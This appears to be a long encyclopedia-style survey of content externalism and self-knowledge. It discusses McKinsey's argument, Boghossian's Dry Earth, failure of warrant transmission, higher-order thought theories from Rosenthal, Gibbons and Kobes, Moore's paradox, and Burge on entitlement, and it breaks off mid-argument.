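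Externalism may not be the only source of the problem. Manuel Pérez Otero argues in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed* (2014) that the problem is an important challenge for every theory of content, and Boghossian agrees on this point. For example, de Sá Pereira imagines seeing a yellow cube and later another exactly like it in the same place. He doubts that he could tell by introspection whether he had formed one concept of "that cube" or two, even if the contents of his thoughts depended only on what was inside his head.

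### Reports of the form "I inferred this from that"

Suppose Oscar tells a friend, "I worked out that the singer we heard once swam in Lake Taupo, because I remembered seeing Pavarotti swim there." He is reporting what he remembers and what he concluded, and claiming that the memory led him to the conclusion. He also implies that the conclusion follows.

If preservative memory works as Burge says, Oscar is right about what he remembers. He also has his conclusion in mind as he reports it, so he cannot mistake it for a conclusion about someone else. The switch gives his friend no reason to doubt that one thought led to the other, though Burge's account doesn't guarantee that it did. The switch does undermine the claim that the conclusion follows, but Oscar has no special authority on that. Anyone who knows about the two singers can correct him on it and still accept his report of what went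 through his mind.

Ordinary people are occasionally in a similar position. A philosopher might have spent years in two departments that use "pragmatism" for different doctrines. She might say she rejected a colleague's view because she remembered a good objection to pragmatism from her student days. A listener can believe that she remembers the objection and that it persuaded her. But he should ask which doctrine the objection was about before accepting that it refutes her colleague's view.

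## Whether self-knowledge would prove facts about the outside world

In the slow-switching cases, externalism seems to leave people knowing too little about their own thoughts. McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argued that it would also let them learn too much about the world from knowing their own thoughts. Suppose that Oscar has never left Earth, and let E be whatever fact about his surroundings externalists think must hold for him to think about water. For now, take E to be the fact that water exists.

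1. Oscar knows from the armchair that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. He can know from the armchair that if he is thinking that water is wet, then E is true.
3. He can deduce E from these two pieces of knowledge without leaving his chair.
4. So he can know from the armchair that E is true.
5. But nobody can know a fact like E without investigating the world.

The last two lines contradict each other. McKinsey thinks that line 1 is what philosophers have traditionally meant by self-knowledge and that externalists have to accept line 2, so either the traditional view or externalism must be wrong.

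Burge's answer to the original worry doesn't solve this problem. He denied that Oscar must know about his surroundings before he can know what he is thinking, and McKinsey agrees. Oscar can know that he exists, for example, without first knowing that his mother does. The problem arises afterwards, when Oscar draws a conclusion from what he knows.

Like the original worry, this one threatens Oscar's peculiar access to his thought, but not necessarily his being better placed than others to know it. Even if he had to learn what he is thinking by watching what he says and does, he would always be there to watch, so hearers would have a reason to give his word more weight. It would be harder, though, to explain why asking him for his evidence is odd.

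### Can anyone know the link from the armchair?

Brueckner replied in 1992 that externalists need not accept line 2. The Twin Earth stories show that contact with H2O is enough for thoughts about water and that contact with XYZ is not, but they don't show that contact with H2O is necessary. Burge had suggested in 1982 that a solitary thinker in a world without water might arrive at the concept of water by theorizing about how hydrogen and oxygen combine.

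Brueckner also thinks the link may be necessary even if we can't work it out by reflection. In McKinsey's own example, Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but nobody can deduce her existence from his just by thinking. McKinsey objects that if externalists mean only this kind of dependence, their view is trivial, because Oscar needs his mother to think anything at all, even that 2 + 2 = 4. If they mean that the existence of water follows logically from the concept of thinking about water, their view is interesting, but Oscar can then deduce by reflection that water exists.

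An obvious answer is that water, unlike Oscar's mother, is relevant to what he is thinking. McKinsey replied in *Accepting the Consequences of Anti-Individualism* (1994) that such a claim about one content is interesting only if it supports a general thesis, and that the general thesis, that many thoughts depend on outside objects, is still trivial. But externalists can instead claim that thoughts with different contents depend on different facts about the thinker's surroundings. If XYZ had filled the lakes, Oscar would have had different thoughts about what he drinks but the same thoughts about arithmetic. This thesis isn't trivial, and Oscar may be unable to work out the details by reflection.

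Still, philosophers came to believe in externalism by imagining cases, which they can do without investigating the world. Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, asks what Oscar would have to know to run the Twin Earth experiment on his own word "water". Oscar must know that he intends the word to name a natural kind, that he has no views about the kind's chemistry, and that his concept isn't built from other concepts the way "bachelor" might be built from "unmarried" and "man". Boghossian thinks Oscar can know all of this by reflection.

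### Water, or someone else who has the concept

People can also learn about things they have never encountered by talking to others. Jessica Brown and Boghossian therefore weaken the conclusion, so that Oscar can deduce only that either water exists or other people who have the concept of water exist. This is hardly less absurd, since nobody should be able to prove just by thinking that he isn't alone in a world without water. Burge accepts that the weaker claim is true of someone who knows no chemistry. In a passage Boghossian quotes, Burge calls it "incredible" that such a person could have beliefs about water if neither water nor a community existed. This leaves open whether Oscar can know the claim by reflection.

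Brown tried to show that Oscar can work out by reflection alone that he belongs to a community of speakers. Suppose he is unsure whether a broad, overstuffed armchair counts as a sofa, and there is a correct answer. If he lived alone, nothing would settle the question, so there must be a community whose usage settles it. Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye answered that a solitary Oscar might have a vague concept. Brown then limited her claim to concepts that aren't vague but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later conceded that Oscar may not be able to tell by reflection alone whether his concept is vague.

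Falvey found another gap. Someone could invent a word, "gliver", for anything that is either gold or silver. He might then be unsure whether a particular ring is gliver, even though the correct answer doesn't depend on any community. Brown replied that this person can tell that his uncertainty comes entirely from his uncertainty about gold and silver. But Noordhof (2004) points out in *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?* that the person might have forgotten that he invented the word.

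The weaker conclusion therefore handles the most obvious counterexample but doesn't cover every other way of getting a concept. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* goes further and denies that the Twin Earth cases support any requirement of causal contact with water. An incompatibilist could add each new possibility to the conclusion, but each addition would make the conclusion less surprising, and it is hard to see how Oscar could know that the list was complete.

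### Dry Earth

Boghossian's most important example is Dry Earth, a planet with no watery liquid. Its people seem to see a clear liquid in their rivers and taps, and they call it "water", but it is a lifelong mirage that they all share. Dry Oscar, who lives there, is just like Oscar on the inside. The example raises the question of what Dry Oscar means by "water".

Perhaps his word is short for a description, such as "the clear, tasteless liquid in the rivers and taps". Boghossian finds this natural but thinks externalists can't accept it. They hold that the word expresses a simple concept on Earth. Boghossian argues that whether a concept is simple or compound depends only on what is in the thinker's head, which is the same in both cases.

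Alternatively, Dry Oscar might have a simple concept too. But then nothing determines whether it would apply to H2O, to XYZ or to some other liquid, because no liquid has ever caused him to use the word. Externalists identify such concepts by what they apply to, so Boghossian concludes that they must say Dry Oscar has no definite concept. It follows that anyone who has the concept of water lives in a world that contains, or once contained, water, and could discover this by reflection.

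Words that turned out to name nothing make this conclusion hard to accept. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists thought light travelled through an invisible ether. They reasoned about these things and designed experiments to detect them, so it would be strange to say they had no definite thoughts. Nuccetelli, in *Knowing that One Knows What One Is Talking About*, uses such cases to argue that externalists should treat line 2 as empirical. Whether a word like "water" names anything depends on its history, which people have to investigate.

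Course notes from the University of Notre Dame suggest a similar reply. We may know by reflection alone that people on a wet planet mean something different by "water" from people on a dry one, but we can't tell that way which kind of planet we live on.

Externalists who give this reply must say what Dry Oscar does mean. Ludlow accepts that surroundings can affect even the structure of a concept, though he admits this is uncomfortable. Other externalists deny that a difference in structure requires a difference inside the head. Neither position seems as implausible as Boghossian's claim that a word can express a definite concept of this kind only if it names something real.

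Brie Gertler objects that this defense undermines line 1. If Oscar can't know the link from the armchair, he can't tell his concept from Dry Oscar's, and so he doesn't seem to know what he is thinking. But her objection assumes that to know a thought, he must be able to tell it from its look-alikes, which Falvey and Owens denied in the slow-switching debate.

### When an argument cannot give you a reason for its conclusion

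Martin Davies and Crispin Wright think that Oscar may know both premises without empirical investigation and still be unable to learn from them that water exists. They rely on a distinction that Wright illustrates with identical twins in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* (2003).

You know Jessica and Jocelyn well but can't tell them apart. A girl who looks just like Jessica walks towards you, and you reason that she is Jessica, so she isn't Jocelyn. The reasoning is valid, but the girl's looks give you a reason to think she is Jessica only if you already have some reason to think she isn't Jocelyn, for instance that Jocelyn is abroad. So you can't use this argument to find out that she isn't Jocelyn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) adds that you could if you had checked her passport, because a passport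 in Jessica's name would count against her being Jocelyn even if you had no idea where Jocelyn was.

A person's warrant for a belief is, roughly, what makes it reasonable for her to hold it. Suppose that she has warrant for p and knows that p entails q. Two principles then need separating:

- **Closure:** she also has warrant for q.
- **Transmission:** she has warrant for q *because* she has warrant for p and knows that p entails q.

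In the case of the twins, closure holds because whenever you have warrant for thinking that the girl is Jessica, you also have warrant for thinking that she isn't Jocelyn. But transmission fails, because you needed the second warrant to get the first. Some compatibilists deny closure instead, but if they were right, you could reasonably say, "That's Jessica, though for all I have reason to believe it may be Jocelyn."

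Wright thinks Oscar is in a similar position. Suppose Boghossian is right that people on Dry Earth only seem to have thoughts about water. To Oscar, really thinking that water is wet feels no different from this illusion. Once he accepts externalism, he can reasonably claim to have the thought only if he is already entitled to dismiss the possibility that his word "water" names nothing. He therefore can't use the thought to find out that the word names something. Davies reaches the same result from the general principle that warrant doesn't transmit from a premise to a conclusion if the thinker couldn't believe the premise unless the conclusion were true.

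Wright's comparison needs some revision. If there were no water, Oscar might be living on Twin Earth, where "water" names XYZ and his thought still has content. So he must take for granted that there is *some* watery liquid around, not that there is H2O. Wright accepts this change. In *McKinsey one more time* (2011), he says philosophers now widely agree that transmission can fail, but still dispute whether it fails in McKinsey's argument.

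Beebee (2000), in *Transfer of Warrant, Begging the Question and Semantic Externalism*, suspects that Davies has confused failing to transmit warrant with failing to persuade a sceptic. An ordinary reader can learn from a newspaper that the Crows won the Grand Final. Someone who doubts that the outside world exists won't be convinced, because she doesn't trust her experience of seeing the newspaper, but her doubt doesn't weaken the ordinary reader's warrant. Beebee thinks that the argument about water may likewise give an ordinary person a reason to believe its conclusion.

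She is right that the two failures differ. But the reader doesn't need to assume that the Crows won in order to trust the newspaper, whereas on Wright's account Oscar does need to assume that "water" names something in order to trust his judgment about his thought. In this respect Oscar is more like the person who meets the twin.

### Does this save armchair self-knowledge?

If Oscar needs a prior warrant for believing that there is watery stuff around him, and that warrant comes from seeing and drinking the stuff, then his knowledge of his own thought depends on experience of the world, and McKinsey was right that externalism rules out armchair self-knowledge. Wright admits this. If the warrant doesn't come from experience, Oscar has an armchair warrant for a claim about the outside world, which is the result that originally seemed absurd.

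Wright chooses the second answer. He thinks people may assume that their words name something unless they have a reason for doubt. Brown, Sawyer and Brueckner object that this already concedes the absurd result, however Oscar got the warrant. Wright can say that permission to assume something is much weaker than evidence for it. A juror may assume that her memory of the trial is sound without having tested it, but she can't offer this assumption as proof that it is. This distinction makes the result less absurd, but it also means that Oscar's self-knowledge rests on something he hasn't established, which is less than Descartes wanted.

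Davies can avoid the choice by not saying where the prior warrant comes from. His account still explains why Oscar's reasoning doesn't prove that water exists, but it doesn't explain how Oscar can know what he is thinking without empirical investigation.

### Accepting the conclusion

Sawyer argued in 1998 that externalists can accept the conclusion. In a passage Beebee quotes, Sawyer compares Oscar's reasoning with memory. She can "look inside" her mind and report that the battle of Hastings was in 1066, and this isn't mysterious, because she learned it from outside sources years ago. Similarly, Oscar can learn by reflection only what he could already have learned by ordinary means. Sawyer doesn't claim to have refuted scepticism about the outside world.

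Noordhof adds that Oscar's discovery is less impressive than it sounds. Oscar can conclude that there is water, or a community with the concept of water, but he couldn't tell this situation from one in which the liquid was XYZ, or one in which he was a brain in a vat and his word "water" referred to electrical stimulations. He can reach a conclusion about H2O without being able to recognize H2O.

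The comparison with Hastings shows that "armchair knowledge" is ambiguous. It can mean knowledge a person can produce now without looking anything up (the weaker sense), or knowledge that doesn't depend on anything she has ever learned from the world (the stronger sense). In the weaker sense, nearly everyone has armchair knowledge that water exists, so McKinsey's conclusion is harmless. It is absurd only in the stronger sense, but people don't need self-knowledge of that kind to say immediately, and without evidence, what they are thinking.

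### Giving up armchair self-knowledge

Some philosophers conclude that self-knowledge depends on experience. Bill Brewer holds that a person can have a concept like water only if they can pick out samples of it by perception. On this view, Oscar knows that water exists before he can think about it, so he can't learn that it exists by reflecting on his thoughts.

A common reply is that a person may need experience to acquire a concept without that experience being the evidence for everything she later knows by using it. For example, a child may have to see blue things to grasp what blue is, but she doesn't need to inspect more of them to know that blue is a colour. The reply works for knowledge that depends only on having the concept, but it is less clear that it works for Oscar if, as Wright thinks, his claim to have the concept also needs support.

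Mark Rowlands thinks that Oscar can know by reflection only that, if his surroundings are as externalism requires, he is thinking that water is wet. Pierre Jacob questions why anyone should give up externalism to protect a traditional view of introspection that he thinks has much less support.

Boghossian credits Stephen Schiffer with an example that suggests how first-person authority might survive such a concession. A man reasons that he has toothache, that toothache requires teeth, and that teeth therefore exist. Boghossian answers that the man can know without empirical investigation that he has a "toothachey" pain, but not that the pain is in a tooth. If he has no teeth, nobody has to believe him when he insists that he has toothache.

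An externalist could try to divide Oscar's report in the same way, leaving the part about water to chemists, but the two cases differ. The toothless man's report is false, and a dentist can correct it by looking in his mouth. Oscar's report would be true on either Earth or Twin Earth. Even if Boghossian is right that it would fail on Dry Earth, Oscar's neighbours there would share his illusion and couldn't correct him.

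## Kobes and the hierarchy of higher-order thoughts

If Oscar knows what he is thinking, something must connect his thought with his judgment about it. Burge held that the judgment contains the thought. The philosopher Bernard Kobes, who tried to extend Burge's view, compares the judgment to an intention, which helps bring about what it represents.

Both describe higher-order thoughts, which are thoughts about one's own mental states. Anna has a first-order thought when she thinks that the water tastes of metal, and a second-order thought when she thinks that she is thinking this. If she then thinks about her second-order thought, she has a third-order thought, and in principle she could keep adding levels forever.

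### Rosenthal's theory of consciousness

The best-known theory of higher-order thoughts, David Rosenthal's, is mainly meant to explain consciousness rather than self-knowledge. It answers a question posed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*: what makes a mental state a conscious one? People have many perceptions, thoughts and emotions that are not conscious. A man can be angry with his brother all through dinner and realise it only on the way home. Rosenthal thinks that a state is conscious when the person is aware, in the right way, of being in it, and that this awareness is itself a thought.

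As Lane and Liang set out the theory, a mental state is conscious just in case the person has a thought that she is in that state, and the thought is:

- *occurrent*, so it isn't enough that she is disposed to have it;
- *assertoric*, so she thinks that she is in the state and doesn't merely imagine, wonder, hope or wish that she is;
- *seemingly noninferential*, so it doesn't seem to her that she has worked it out from something else.

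Suppose the man's wife points out during dinner that he is gripping his fork like a weapon, and he concludes that he must be angry. He now has a thought about his anger, but the anger still isn't conscious on Rosenthal's theory, because he knows he inferred that he was angry.

Other philosophers think consciousness requires no such thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, some of them hold that a state is conscious if it is poised to affect the organism's decisions. If they are right, Anna can consciously think about the water without thinking anything about her own mind until someone asks.

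None of Rosenthal's conditions requires the higher-order thought to be true or specifies how it gets its content. A person may even have inferred it, as long as she didn't notice the inference. So Rosenthal could be right about consciousness without having explained why anyone should believe what people say about their own thoughts. Whether we should believe them depends on how the higher-order thought is related to the thought it is about.

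### Containment and causation

On Burge's account, nothing has to carry the content from one level to the other. Begby's review of Burge's collected essays, *Cognition through Understanding*, quotes Burge's description of the judgment as "logically locked" onto the content it contains.

Gibbons holds that a conscious thought and the belief that one is having it are separate states, and that the thought must cause the belief, much as pain causes people to believe that they are in pain. Rosenthal explicitly denies that the two must be causally related, so Gibbons defends the requirement with two examples. In the first, a man reads Freud and comes to believe that he has a certain subconscious desire. His belief doesn't make the desire conscious. Rosenthal can agree, because the man inferred the belief from a book. In the second, a neuroscientist implants the same belief in the man's brain. The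 man hasn't inferred it, yet Gibbons thinks the desire still isn't conscious, because it played no part in causing the belief.

Readers may disagree about whether the desire in the second example is conscious, but the example is more convincing about knowledge. If the neuroscientist chose the belief at random, the man doesn't know about his desire even if he happens to have it. Gibbons compares this with ordinary objects. Nobody would say that a woman knows about a particular table if the table had nothing to do with her belief.

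Gibbons thinks it is more informative to say that the lower thought gives the higher one its content than to say, as many externalists do, that the same surroundings determine both. The surroundings might determine each content separately, and a thinker could then ask how she knows that they match. On Burge's view, the higher thought contains the lower one, which already rules this out, so the criticism applies mainly to externalists who mention only the surroundings.

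But the lower thought can pass on only the concepts in its content. A cook who believes that the water is boiling and a cook who wants the water to be boiling have thoughts with the same content. Each thought passes the concepts of water and boiling to the cook's belief about his own mind, but it can't pass on the concept of belief or desire, because the cook is thinking about the water, not about believing or wanting. So Gibbons's account doesn't explain how either cook knows which attitude he has.

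### Kobes's telic thoughts

Kobes's proposal relies on a distinction between two *directions of fit*. Kriegel (2013), in *Understanding conative phenomenology*, traces talk of this distinction to Elizabeth Anscombe's work in the 1950s. She illustrated it with a shopping list. If a shopper's basket doesn't match his list, he should change what is in the basket. But if a detective follows him and lists what he buys, and her list doesn't match the basket, she should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they ought to fit the world. Intentions are like the shopper's list because the person tries to make the world fit them. Kobes calls states like beliefs *thetic* and states like intentions and desires *telic*.

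Higher-order thoughts seem to belong with beliefs, as Rosenthal's assertoric condition requires. Kriegel cites Kobes's *Telic higher-order thoughts and Moore's paradox* (1995) for the opposite suggestion, that the higher-order state is a "pro-attitude" with a telic direction of fit. On this view, Anna's second-order thought is more like a resolution to believe something than a note that she believes it.

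Kobes applied the idea to first-person authority in "Mental Content and Hot Self-Knowledge" (1996), where "hot" is a pun on "higher-order thought". Reboul (2004), in *Reflections and Replies*, reviews the volume in which the paper later appeared with a reply from Burge. According to her, Kobes holds that ascribing a thought to oneself is active and somewhat like a performance, and that thinkers know their own performances. He borrows from the theory of speech acts, which separates what a speaker says from the force with which she says it. For example, "You will close the door" can be a prediction or an order.

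Kobes starts from Burge's view that a higher-order thought shares the content of the lower-order thought it is about. Critics doubted that this view could cover memories of past thoughts or thoughts about historical people and events, such as the thought that Socrates drank some hemlock. Kobes answers by treating the thinker as an agent whose relation to her own self-ascription is telic, or goal-directed.

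We can reconstruct his answer with the example of Anna, who has been unsure whether her water is safe. She thinks about its taste and the age of the pipes, and concludes, "I believe it's unsafe." She is making up her mind, not looking inward for a belief that was already there. She knows that the result is a belief and not a doubt in roughly the way that someone who makes a promise knows that she is promising. If this is right, Kobes can explain how people know their attitudes, which Burge's 1988 account and Gibbons's causal account both leave out.

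Kobes's reconstruction still needs Burge's point that the two levels share a content, because an aim cannot give a thought its content. Anna can't aim to believe that the water is unsafe unless she can already think about water. It is also hard to see how agency could explain knowledge of past thoughts, since Anna can't now make herself have thought about the pipes yesterday. Burge relies on preservative memory to explain that knowledge.

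Kobes later returned to externalism in *Unity of Consciousness and Bi-Level Externalism* (2000), a critical notice of Susan Hurley's book *Consciousness in Action*. He presents her view that the contents of conscious perceptions and intentions depend directly on relations between a person's sensory inputs and her outputs. For example, a shopper who notices wrapping paper turns her head and reaches for it, and her movements change what she sees next. This is Hurley's view about perception and action, not Kobes's account of how thoughts about thoughts get their content.

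| Relation between the levels | Which level produces the other? | Can the higher thought occur without the lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Containment (Burge) | Neither, since one is part of the other | No, if it says only that one has the content in mind |
| Causation (Gibbons) | The lower produces the higher | Yes, if something else produces it |
| Telic (reconstructed from Kobes) | The higher helps to produce the lower | Yes, if the aim fails |

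### Can people know their beliefs by making them?

Burge largely agrees with Kobes. He accepts that some knowledge of one's attitudes is performative, and he thinks it is safer than knowledge of physical actions. A woman whose arm is numb may, through no fault of her own, think she is raising it when it hasn't moved, but Burge doesn't think people can be wrong about their own minds in quite this way. He still denies that performance can fully explain first-person authority, because forming a belief is often not something a person does, especially when the belief comes from perception.

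This is a serious limit on the telic account. When Anna drinks the water, she finds that she believes it tastes of metal, without having decided that it does. Her friends take her word for this belief as readily as for the ones she reached by weighing evidence.

Kriegel raises a difficulty even for decisions. He finds in Paul Ricœur the idea that a person's awareness of making a decision is itself a kind of deciding. Kriegel replies that to decide to hang a painting in the living room rather than the bedroom, he must already have some idea of what it would be for the painting to hang there. Similarly, to decide to be someone who makes a certain decision, he must represent himself as making it, and this representation isn't an aim. He considers combining the two kinds of awareness but finds the result "a little baroque" and leaves the question open.

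His objection suggests what a telic thought would lack, though it isn't aimed at Kobes. A man who intends to give up smoking knows what he is trying to do, but he doesn't know from the intention alone that he has succeeded. Likewise, if Anna aims to believe that the water is unsafe, she needs more than that aim to know that she now believes it.

A more recent account may avoid part of this problem. Peacocke, in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do*, argues that people can intentionally control the kind of attitude they take in conscious thought, and that when they do, they know which kind it is. For example, someone can set out to judge, rather than imagine, what the capital of Australia is, but she can't simply choose to judge that it is Sydney. So a person may know by acting that she is judging, even though the evidence determines what she judges. This resembles Kobes's idea that self-knowledge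 is active, but it doesn't require people to believe things at will.

### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd for someone to say that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but doesn't believe that he did. Yet the philosopher John Williams explains that the statement could be true, since the speaker may have forgotten going. Sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that p" therefore aren't contradictions, and someone else could say the same thing about the speaker without absurdity.

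The paradox suggests that a person's view of the world and her view of her own beliefs are closely connected. If people learned what they believed only by watching themselves, as Ryle is often taken to have thought, Anna might reasonably say, "The pipes are lead, but judging by how I keep drinking the water, I don't believe it." Smithies also objects to Ryle in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, arguing that people can know about beliefs that have no relevant effect on their behaviour.

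Containment does not explain the paradox. It guarantees only that Anna has the content in mind, whereas Moore's sentence denies that she *believes* it.

The causal account does better. Suppose that Anna consciously believes the whole of "The pipes are lead, but I don't believe that they are."

1. She consciously believes that the pipes are lead.
2. If Gibbons is right, this belief causes her to believe that she believes it.
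3. She also believes that she doesn't believe it.
4. So she has contradictory beliefs about her own mind.

This explains the absurdity without making Moore's sentence itself contradictory, but it depends on the causal link in the second step. If that link were broken, Anna would have no contradictory beliefs, yet she would still seem irrational, and not just the victim of a fault in her brain. Nico Silins's reply doesn't depend on the link. According to Gregory (2024), in *Speaking Sense*, Silins holds that a conscious judgment that p *justifies* a person in ascribing to herself the belief that p. On this view, Anna has good reason to think that she believes the pipes are lead, and she goes against that reason when she affirms Moore's sentence, whether or not the second-order belief has formed.

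Williams compares Moore's sentence with a longer one, "p, but I don't believe that I believe that p", and argues that the longer one is less absurd. The causal account can explain this too. Suppose Anna consciously believes "the pipes are lead, but I don't believe that I believe they are lead". Her belief about the pipes causes her to believe that she believes they are lead. According to the sentence, she has no such second-order belief, so she is wrong about herself. But her two beliefs about herself, that she believes the pipes are lead and that she doesn't believe that she believes it, don't contradict each other. A direct contradiction arises only if she becomes conscious of the second-order belief and it produces another belief. Williams also argues that adding more layers doesn't reduce the absurdity further, which makes sense if the direct contradiction has already gone.

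The title of Kobes's 1995 paper links Moore's paradox to telic thoughts. One possible reconstruction of the link is that "I don't believe it" expresses an aim. On this reading, Anna accepts that the pipes are lead while aiming not to accept it, like someone who says yes to an invitation while resolving not to go. This captures the impression that she has failed to make up her mind rather than merely misdescribed it.

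However, people don't always use "I believe" to express an aim. A woman in therapy may say, "My mother did nothing wrong, but apparently I believe she did." Her remark isn't absurd, because she is describing herself as another person might. The telic reading fits people who are deciding what to think better than it fits people who are discovering what they already think.

### Three levels at once

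The difference between the three relations becomes clearer with one more level. Suppose Oscar has these thoughts:

| Level | Thought |
|---|---|
| 1 | Water is wet. |
| 2 | I am thinking that water is wet. |
| 3 | I am thinking that I am thinking that water is wet. |

Let p be the thought that water is wet, and let T(p) mean "I am now thinking that p", where thinking something only means having it in mind. The third level is T(T(p)). Under containment, Oscar can't judge that T(T(p)) without having T(p) in mind, and he can't have T(p) in mind without having p in mind. So when he judges that T(T(p)), both T(p) and T(T(p)) are true. However many levels there are, thinking the top-level thought makes every self-ascription in the hierarchy true, although it doesn't make it true that water is wet.

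After a slow switch, all three levels change together. If each level could get its content separately, each could be about either water or twin water, and six of the eight possible combinations would mix the two liquids. Containment allows only the two in which every level is about the same liquid.

Under causation, there are two links, one from the first level to the second and one from the second to the third, and either can fail. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each link works 95 per cent of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that both work is

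0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025,

or about 90 per cent. With ten links it would be about 60 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates, and the links may well not be independent. If the main cause of failure were tiredness, for example, both would tend to fail on the same evenings, and the chance that both work would be closer to 95 per cent.

A broken link also doesn't have to produce a mistake about water. Oscar may be so absorbed in what he is doing that he forms no belief about his thought. A working link always passes on the right content. Gibbons allows that people can form false beliefs about their own minds, but they do so in other ways, such as by applying a psychological theory to themselves.

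On the telic account, Oscar's third-level thought would be an aim to have an aim. People sometimes have such aims. Someone who can't face a choice on Monday, for example, may decide to decide by Friday. But she may still not decide by then, or she may decide and not act on her decision. Adding a level therefore adds another point at which she can fail.

### Why the levels can stop

If every conscious thought needed another conscious thought about it, Anna would need infinitely many thoughts to be conscious of the taste of her water. Rosenthal avoids this by allowing the higher-order thought to be unconscious. Gibbons gives much the same answer. Usually Anna pays attention to the water, and her belief that she is thinking about it stays unconscious. When someone asks what she is thinking, that belief becomes conscious and causes an unconscious third-order belief. The highest-order belief isn't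 conscious, so there is no reason to expect it to cause another.

This means that nearly everyone has many beliefs about their own thoughts without ever noticing those beliefs. Similarly, people believe that their kitchen has a floor without thinking about it every time they walk in.

Containment produces no regress because Burge doesn't say that a thought needs a higher one to be conscious. Anna can add a level whenever she likes, but the thought she started with doesn't depend on it. A telic account doesn't need an endless series of aims either, since a person can decide to leave the room without first deciding to decide. Kriegel also thinks the threat of an infinite regress of decisions is only apparent.

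### Higher-order thoughts with no target

Suppose the neuroscientist now gives Anna the thought that she wants a cigarette, although she has no such desire. The thought is occurrent and assertoric, and it doesn't seem to her that she inferred it. It therefore has all the features Rosenthal requires of a higher-order thought, but the desire it would make conscious doesn't exist. If she says that she wants a cigarette, she will be sincere but wrong, and she may be unable to tell that she is wrong from how the thought seems to her.

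On Gibbons's account, the thought isn't knowledge because no desire caused it. But Anna can't check by reflection whether a desire caused it, so this explanation helps her less than it helps a philosopher who knows the whole story.

Containment guarantees that Anna has the idea of smoking a cigarette in mind, but not that she desires to smoke one, because the desire is not part of her judgment.

It is normal for a telic higher-order thought to have no target at first, because people usually aim at things that don't exist yet. A shopping list isn't mistaken while the basket is empty. Anna makes a mistake only if she confuses the aim with its result and announces that she has made up her mind when she hasn't. The juror who found at the vote that he had reached no verdict had made this mistake.

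### Does climbing a level help anyone compare thoughts?

Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether he now means the same thing by "water" as he did years ago, and thinking about his own thinking does not help. When he moves from "I am thinking that water is wet" to "I am thinking that I am thinking that water is wet", he uses the same concept of water again and adds only the ideas of himself and of thinking. To compare two contents, he would need to judge whether one thought is the same as another, and he cannot get that judgment by adding more levels.

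The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* mentions a related criticism of Burge, that Oscar may not understand his first-order thought well enough to count as knowing it. If he understands it badly, repeating it inside a longer thought won't improve his understanding.

The other two relations don't help Oscar. If a thought causes a belief about itself, the belief inherits the thought's content, along with any confusion about how that content compares with others. Oscar could also resolve to use "water" exactly as he did as a boy. The resolution might succeed if his memory has kept the old concept, but he couldn't tell by reflection that it had succeeded.

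Giving up externalism may not remove the difficulty. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* argues that comparing contents is at least as much of a problem for theories on which content depends only on what is inside the thinker.

Gibbons gives an example that doesn't involve another planet. A woman has two cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of the family. They look alike and she has never seen them together, so she thinks they are one man. At dinner with her mother's relatives, she remembers a wedding and says, "Vinnie sure can dance." Later, with her father's relatives, she remembers a party and says it again. Gibbons thinks she is talking about a different cousin each time, because a different man is responsible for each memory. On both evenings, she could correctly add that she was thinking that Vinnie can dance, and that she was thinking that she was thinking it. She would still believe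 that she had praised the same cousin twice, until a relative told her there were two.

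## Burge on entitlement and critical reasoning

The woman with two cousins called Vinnie can't be wrong that she is thinking that Vinnie can dance, but she can be wrong about what she believes, what she intends and what her reasons are.

Burge took up these harder cases in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his work on self-knowledge into three periods. In the first, he gave his 1988 account of judgments that make themselves true. In the second, he asked what entitles people to rely on their judgments about their ordinary beliefs and reasons, even though these judgments do not make themselves true. In the third, in lectures published in 2011, he explained what kinds of mistake these judgments allow.

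Burge's 1996 answer starts from the fact that people check their beliefs. Anna, for example, has concluded that her water is unsafe because it tastes of metal and her old house probably has lead pipes. When she later goes over her reasons, she remembers reading that lead in water has no taste, so the taste isn't a sign of it. She also realizes that old houses often have new pipes, and she doesn't know when hers were last replaced. She decides that she has very little reason to think the water is unsafe, so she stops believing it and plans to have the water tested.

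To do this, Anna has to know that she believes the water is unsafe and isn't just toying with the idea, and what she takes to support the belief. She can't learn either from a judgment that makes itself true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related worry, that self-verifying judgments give only a "hollow" self-knowledge if they don't reveal enough about a thinker's reasons to keep her from simple fallacies like the Pavarotti inference.

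### Entitlement and justification

Burge distinguishes two kinds of warrant for a belief. A person has a *justification* when she has reasons that support the belief. An *entitlement* is a warrant that doesn't consist in having reasons, and a person can have one without being able to state or understand it.

A small child sees a ball roll under the sofa and believes it is there. She can't explain why anyone should trust eyesight, and she may not even have the concept of evidence, but it would be strange to deny that she knows where the ball is. As Begby points out, philosophers who require reasons for all knowledge have to say that young children and animals know nothing.

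According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the child is entitled to her belief only if her visual system is working properly and produces reliable beliefs in the kind of environment that shaped it. She doesn't have to know that she meets these conditions, and they aren't her evidence, because evidence is something a person has and uses. A belief can have both kinds of warrant. An optician who sees the ball has the same entitlement as the child, and can also give reasons for trusting her eyes.

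On this division, judgments that make themselves true have a justification, because anyone who understands such a judgment already has a reason to accept it. Judgments about ordinary beliefs depend on entitlement, which fits how odd it is to ask people for evidence of what they believe.

Anna's entitlement still needs an explanation, because a person with a hunch about a horse race has no reasons either, and he isn't entitled to his belief. In the child's case, a reliable visual system is a large part of the explanation. For self-knowledge, Burge appeals to the role of judgments about one's own attitudes in reasoning like Anna's.

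### The argument of 1996

In outline, Burge argues as follows.

1. Critical reasoning includes evaluating one's own attitudes and the reasons for them.
2. The evaluation must bear directly on those attitudes. If a person reasonably finds that a belief of hers has no support, she thereby has a reason to change it.
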